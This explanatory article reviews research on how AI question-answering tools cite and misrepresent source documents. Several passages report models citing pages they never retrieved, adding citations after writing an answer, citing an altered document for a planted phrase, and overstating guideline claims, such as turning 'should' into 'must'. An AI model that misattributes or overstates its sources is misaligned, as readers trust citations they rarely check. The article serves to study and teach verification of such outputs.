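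The researchers tested this on about 500 questions from the trial, using two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.3 70B. With ordinary prompts, 18–54% of answers cited at least one page that the search hadn't retrieved, compared with none with EvidenT. EvidenT also raised the share of answers citing at least one source that experts had marked as sufficient. Compared with the better of the two ordinary prompts, that share rose from 52% to 77% for the smaller model and from 73% to 93% for the larger one. The extra steps added about two seconds per question.

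Kabra and colleagues label the first measure "hallucination", but it checks only whether the cited pages were among those retrieved. An answer with an invented claim and a valid link would still get a perfect score. The check also runs before the model writes the final answer, and no later step compares that answer with the passages.

A copied passage can contain an important error and still pass. Suppose the model copies a 24-word clause but changes "two months" to "three months" in the middle. The changed word affects five of the clause's 20 five-word sequences. The other 15 still match, so the overlap is 75% and the program keeps the passage with the wrong number. A stricter limit would catch this, but it would also cut more passages with harmless differences. Copying by pointer, as in Anthropic's feature, avoids the problem.

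### Citations added after the answer

Some tools write an answer first and then look for sources that agree with it. Their citations can't show what the model used to write the answer, even if the sources support it. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool gave answers that relied on an overruled case without citing it. They suspect that the tool added citations in a second step and left out cases marked as no longer good law, which would leave the claims that most needed checking without citations.

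*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* describes an experiment on whether a model attaches citations just because the words match. The researchers used Command R+, a Cohere model designed to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it a question and five Wikipedia passages, and it wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then added a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document. The bare phrase supports no claim about penguins. They asked the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered document for the phrase.

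The phrase reappeared in the new answer in 63–70% of cases. When the researchers added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document as its source in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The difference probably reflects the order in which Command R+ works. It first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, then writes a version with them. The model is likely to exclude a random document in the first step, but a relevant one is still available when it adds citations, and a matching phrase may be enough for the model to cite it.

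The paper's summary describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful, which is a broader description than the experiment supports. The 57% is the share of cases in which the model cited a document that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. Even in those cases, the model may have taken the answer from the right passage and then added a citation to the altered document. The experiment shows that this model sometimes cited a document for a phrase that the document contained but didn't explain. It tested only one model, which is now old.

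### Whether readers check citations

Errors like these do less harm if readers look at the sources. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were bracketed numbers, and hovering over one showed a web address. Some people got addresses relevant to the answer, while others got addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

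Even the relevant links came from a Google search that the researchers ran on the finished answer, so the model had used none of the cited pages. Nobody had checked that those pages supported what it wrote.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The researchers conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but their evidence for random citations is weak. In their statistical model, a citation adds 0.39 points and randomness takes away 0.27, which leaves a gain of only about 0.13. They made one direct comparison, between answers without citations and answers with random citations that people had checked, and found no significant difference in trust.

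The effect of random citations is doubtful, because a random citation looks the same as a relevant one until someone moves the mouse over it, and people did this for only about one answer in ten. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as coming from ten different people, which makes small differences between the groups look more certain than they are. The safest reading is that a citation raises trust slightly, probably even for readers who don't look at it.

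People checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. These numbers probably overstate how carefully people read, since Ding and colleagues counted hovering the mouse over a citation as a check. Hovering showed the address but not the page, and some of it may have been accidental.

People asking about their own lease have more reason to check a citation than paid volunteers asking a chatbot whatever came to mind, and a link to the right page of a PDF makes checking easier. But if they checked only as often as the volunteers did, they would look at the source for about ten of every hundred answers with a bad citation, and they would still have to notice that it didn't support the answer.

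People who checked a citation tended to trust that answer less, perhaps because they checked the answers they already doubted. Seeing an irrelevant address had no measurable effect on their trust in the chatbot's next answers.

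## Checking one answer against its PDF

Users of several chatbots seem to look at sources only a little more often than the volunteers in the study by Ding and colleagues. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over references less than 25% of the time on every system and clicked them even less. Clicking is only the start of a check, because a quotation can be real and on the right page but still wrong. The newsroom study by Hagar and colleagues contains an example.

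### A quotation that passes the check

Suppose someone uploads the study's PDF to a question-answering tool and asks how ChatGPT compared with NotebookLM. This is a constructed answer:

ChatGPT hallucinated in 6 of 15 responses (40%) and NotebookLM in 2 of 15 (13%). NotebookLM hallucinated less because its citations keep its answers close to its sources.

Searching the PDF for "6 of 15" takes a few seconds and turns up "6 of 15 for ChatGPT" in the results section. The tool's name is right and 6 out of 15 is 40%, so the passage supports the claim. A reader who stopped checking here would be satisfied.

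But the methods section, one page earlier, gives ChatGPT only 10 responses, because its projects couldn't hold the largest set of documents.

The paper appears to have swapped the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT's should be 4 of 10, and Gemini's 6 of 15. The swap is hard to notice because both come to 40% and the total is 12 of 40 either way.

Another calculation does show the difference. Hagar and colleagues classed five hallucinations as alarming and give their share as 14%, which implies a total of 35 to 37. They also give the average number of hallucinations in each affected response: 4 for Gemini, 1.5 for ChatGPT and 3 for NotebookLM. With the counts as printed, the total is

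$$4\times4+6\times1.5+2\times3=31$$

and with the counts swapped it is

$$6\times4+4\times1.5+2\times3=36$$

Five is 16% of 31 but 14% of 36, so the swapped counts fit.

The end of the constructed answer also overstates the paper's claim. The paper says NotebookLM's lower rate "suggests" its citations help, but the answer uses "because", which presents the citations as an established cause.

A better answer would give both counts for ChatGPT and explain that 4 of 10 is probably right. A tool that sends the model only a few passages may leave out the methods section, and the model would then have no evidence that the counts conflict.

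Published papers often contain mistakes, and a tool that keeps to the document will repeat them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as faulty calculations or tables, in AI papers. It found an average of 5.9 errors per paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Many may be trivial, and some may be the checker's mistakes.

### The steps and what they miss

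The table gives a fuller check. The first two steps test the tool and only need to be done once per PDF. The next five check a single answer, and the last two are for answers that a quotation can't confirm or refute.

| Step | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a detail from the last page and one from a chart or table | Failed uploads, cut-off text, images the tool ignores | Gaps elsewhere in the file |
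| Ask a question whose answer is known to be absent | A model that readily makes up answers | A model that does so occasionally |
| Split the answer into claims and ask for an exact quotation for each | Claims with no source | Invented quotations |
| Search the PDF for each quotation | Invented or altered quotations, wrong page numbers | Real quotations that don't support the claim |
| Read the text around it, including headings and table labels | Lost exceptions, figures for the wrong year | Contradictions in other sections |
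| Check who made the claim and how firmly | Opinions restated as facts, "may" turned into "does" | Mistakes by the document's author |
| Recompute figures and look for them elsewhere in the PDF | Bad arithmetic, inconsistent counts | Mistakes that leave the totals unchanged |
| If the answer is "not stated", search for keywords and synonyms | Information the tool overlooked | Unexpected wording, text inside images |
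| Compare a list or summary with the table of contents | Skipped sections | Points left out of a section the answer does cover |

The main weakness of this check is that it can miss what the answer leaves out. Five of the nine steps start from something in the answer, so they can't reveal a missing exception or finding. The last two steps find some omissions, but only reading the document can show that nothing important is missing.

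The first step is needed because a model may answer confidently about a file it never received. With the newsroom paper, a reader could ask the model to quote the last question in the appendix, which comes after the references. Asking for the title would be a poor test because the file name may contain it. A correct reply shows only that the tool can reach that passage.

For the second step, the question should be close to the document's subject, because one about the football World Cup would be too easy. A good question for this paper is "In how many responses did ChatGPT hallucinate when it had all 300 documents?", because ChatGPT never received all 300.

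A wrong answer to such a question is more informative than a right one. A model with a 25% fabrication rate, about the median in Roig's 40-page test, would still pass three in a row about 42% of the time if its errors were independent.

### Asking for quotations

OpenAI suggests a prompt for answers that users can audit. It tells the model to use only the attached document and to reply in a fixed form: the question, a short answer, the number and title of the section it used, and the exact text. If the model can't find the answer, it should reply only that it found no information.

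With the newsroom paper, a model that followed this prompt could correctly give section 5.1, its title and the words "6 of 15 for ChatGPT". These details make the passage easier to find but don't direct the reader to the methods section.

The model generates this quotation itself, so the reader still has to search the PDF for it. Searching for five or six distinctive words works better than searching for a whole passage, because a line break or hyphen can stop a PDF viewer from finding a long match. In a scan without a text layer, the search finds nothing even if the quotation is real.

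Strong models now quote accurately, but their quotations often cover only part of the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about four medical guidelines and told them to attach a quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but a language model acting as judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand and mostly agreed with the judge.

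In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Its quotation included the dose and the purpose but not when to start. Details missing from a quotation were usually elsewhere in the text the model had received. When a language model searched that text for more evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. A quotation that supports only part of a claim is therefore a reason to read further, but it usually doesn't mean the model made up the rest.

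OpenAI's form has space for only one passage, however many facts the answer contains. Asking for a quotation to support each part of every claim should work better. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar instruction, and most models improved, though many claims still lacked full support.

Some of the claims were stronger or broader than the guideline. A model might turn "should" into "must", or apply advice for patients with diabetes to everyone. The judge found that Claude Opus 5 had overstated the strength of 40 of its 658 claims. These errors are easy to miss because the quotation has the right subject and most of the right words.

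For this part of the check, Hagar and colleagues suggest asking whether the document makes this argument or only mentions the topic, who made the claim, and whether the text supports the answer's description of the document. They advise journalists to look most closely at interpretation, but the example from their paper shows that a figure may also need more than a quick search.

### Missing answers, lists and summaries

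If a tool replies that the document doesn't mention something, the reader has no quotation to check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question a search-based tool about their own papers. When one scientist asked about the design of a microphone system, the tool replied that the text didn't state it, although the paper's whole purpose was to explain it. Another time, the tool replied that the paper gave no numerical results, although they were in a table on page 8.

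A keyword search can catch this if the reader tries several words. A paper may discuss "acoustic emissions" where a reader would look for "noise", or put its results under "experimental validation". In a lease, a rule about pets may use the word "animals". Searching for "sublet" also finds "subletting", so it is best to start with the shortest form of a word.

Lists are harder to check because they can leave things out. If someone asks for the newsroom study's limitations, a tool could give only the three under that heading: the single topic, the differences between the tools and the small sample. It would miss another important limitation in the methods section, which is that one person annotated all the responses. Comparing the answer with the paper's headings wouldn't reveal the omission.

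Asking a second model to look for gaps may not help much. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important information, and had AI systems review the papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions. In one, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions.

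These systems had only the altered papers, whereas a model checking a summary can compare it with the PDF. That should make the task easier, although in AbsenceBench, an earlier test Litvak cites, models were bad at finding deletions even when they had both versions.

### Experts with a checklist

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also tested whether a checklist helps. Ten scientists each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers, then went through a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors.

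| Error | Experts who reported it without the checklist | Experts who reported it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Made-up page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Made-up citation details, such as authors or dates | 1 | 8 |

The last column apparently counts only experts who hadn't already reported the error. All ten had noticed misunderstandings on their own, so the checklist had little to add there. It made the biggest difference for citations, which only one expert had deliberately checked before. (The paper's table gives eight experts for this error, but the text names only five. The text may list only some of them, but a tool could quote either number.)

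No group in the experiment reread the answers without the checklist, so extra time may explain some of the gain. It probably doesn't explain the jump from one to eight, because the experts hadn't been looking at citations at all. The tool used an older, fairly small model, Mixtral 8x7B, so current tools may make different errors.

A checklist seems most useful for errors that readers wouldn't think to look for. But going through 34 questions tired the experts, and few people would do that for an answer about a lease. Most readers also know less about the document than these scientists, who had written the papers and could easily tell when an answer missed the main point. One expert worried that other readers wouldn't know when an answer had ignored an important section.

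An answer can also be accurate and still not answer the question. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and instead got a mostly correct description of their properties and uses. Every quotation in such an answer could match the PDF, so it helps to reread the question after checking them.

### Automatic checkers

Software can do part of this work, most simply by looking for the answer's words and numbers in the source. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker of this kind that scores a value taken from an invoice. An exact match in the text earns 0.30, a position next to the right label, such as "Total Due", earns 0.40, and a valid format and a plausible size earn 0.15 each. A correct total of €1,234.56 scores 1. If the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, the score falls to about 0.30.

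"6 of 15" would probably do well on a test like this, because the paper has it right next to "ChatGPT".

Matching also works poorly on ordinary prose, because a true answer may be worded differently from the source and a false one may reuse its words. Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked unsupported passages. Given a random pair of responses, one with a hallucination and one without, matching rated the one with the hallucination as more suspicious 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On answers to questions, the figure was only 57%.

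Language models that judged whether the source supported each response did much better, scoring about 0.85. Averaging their ratings with the matching scores didn't improve the result. The researchers work for a company that sells AI systems to businesses, but their own matching method did worse.

Developers can also train a small model specifically for this job. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 4 billion weights, trained to classify a claim as supported or unsupported and to justify its verdict. Its balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, which is the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches, was 84.0%.

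| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 984 | 282 |
| Supported claims | 1,396 | 13,649 |

HalluGuard caught 78% of the unsupported claims, but only 41% of its warnings were right, because supported claims were so much more common. If a share $u$ of claims is unsupported, the share of correct warnings is

$$\frac{0.777\,u}{0.777\,u+0.093\,(1-u)}$$

In this test, $u$ was about 8%. If only 1% of a tool's claims were unsupported, about 8% of the warnings would be right, and a reader might soon start ignoring them. Accepted claims were more reliable, with only 2% unsupported.

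Newer checkers are more accurate. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists one with a balanced accuracy of 90.5% on RAGTruth. That checker averaged 79.5% over eleven sets of claims, compared with 75.7% for HalluGuard. The product that Hobbs and Hinson sell, also called GauntletScore, had the same 79.5% average. It has several models check each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only if two agree.

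Summaries of long news articles were much harder to check. The six other systems with the highest averages scored 64–68%, compared with 50% for guessing. GauntletScore reached 76%, but it still missed 24 of the 57 unsupported summaries. It did better than one of its component models partly because it read summaries one sentence at a time, which is a good reason to split up an answer when checking it by hand.

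Checkers tend to be less accurate on longer texts. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy fell from 81% on texts under 200 words to 77% on those of 800 words or more, and 800 words is little more than a page. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, also found that models did worse when they had to find the evidence in longer or multiple sources. All six models in their Japanese test were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, so a checker may be least accurate on the claim the reader cares about most.

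People don't always agree on what counts as support either. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on 88% of 49 claims. Three model judges agreed with one annotator on 90–95% of a separate sample. But GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the other annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

These checkers test only the claims in an answer, so a summary that leaves out the most important finding can still get a perfect score.

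### Checking compared with reading

Showing readers the relevant passages can save time. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people judge answers about three wildlife conservation articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. Some people had the full PDF, some had three passages chosen by keyword search, and others had a language model's explanation of the answer.

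People given the passages were faster than those given the PDF and about as accurate. The explanations saved time too, but people who read them missed more of the wrong answers. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to justify the answer even when it was false. The researchers think the full PDF may still be better for complex answers.

Seeing more evidence doesn't always change how people use an answer. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used a system that compared each claim in an answer with evidence from the source. They trusted the answers less than when they had ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way, partly because they were short of time and found the system slow and complicated.

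For a paper as short as the newsroom paper, it makes more sense to read the paper than to check an answer against it. Its main text has roughly 3,000 words, which takes 12 or 13 minutes to read if a person reads 240 words a minute. If each claim takes two minutes to check, the five or so claims in the constructed answer take about ten minutes, and the reader could still miss whatever the answer left out.

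The tenant's 40-page lease has 24,000 words and would take 100 minutes to read, as long as checking 50 claims. Checking one answer about the notice period is much quicker. The tenant can save more time by checking only the answers that matter. Before giving notice, it is worth reading the whole notice clause and the special conditions at the back, but an answer about which day to put the bins out can probably go unchecked.
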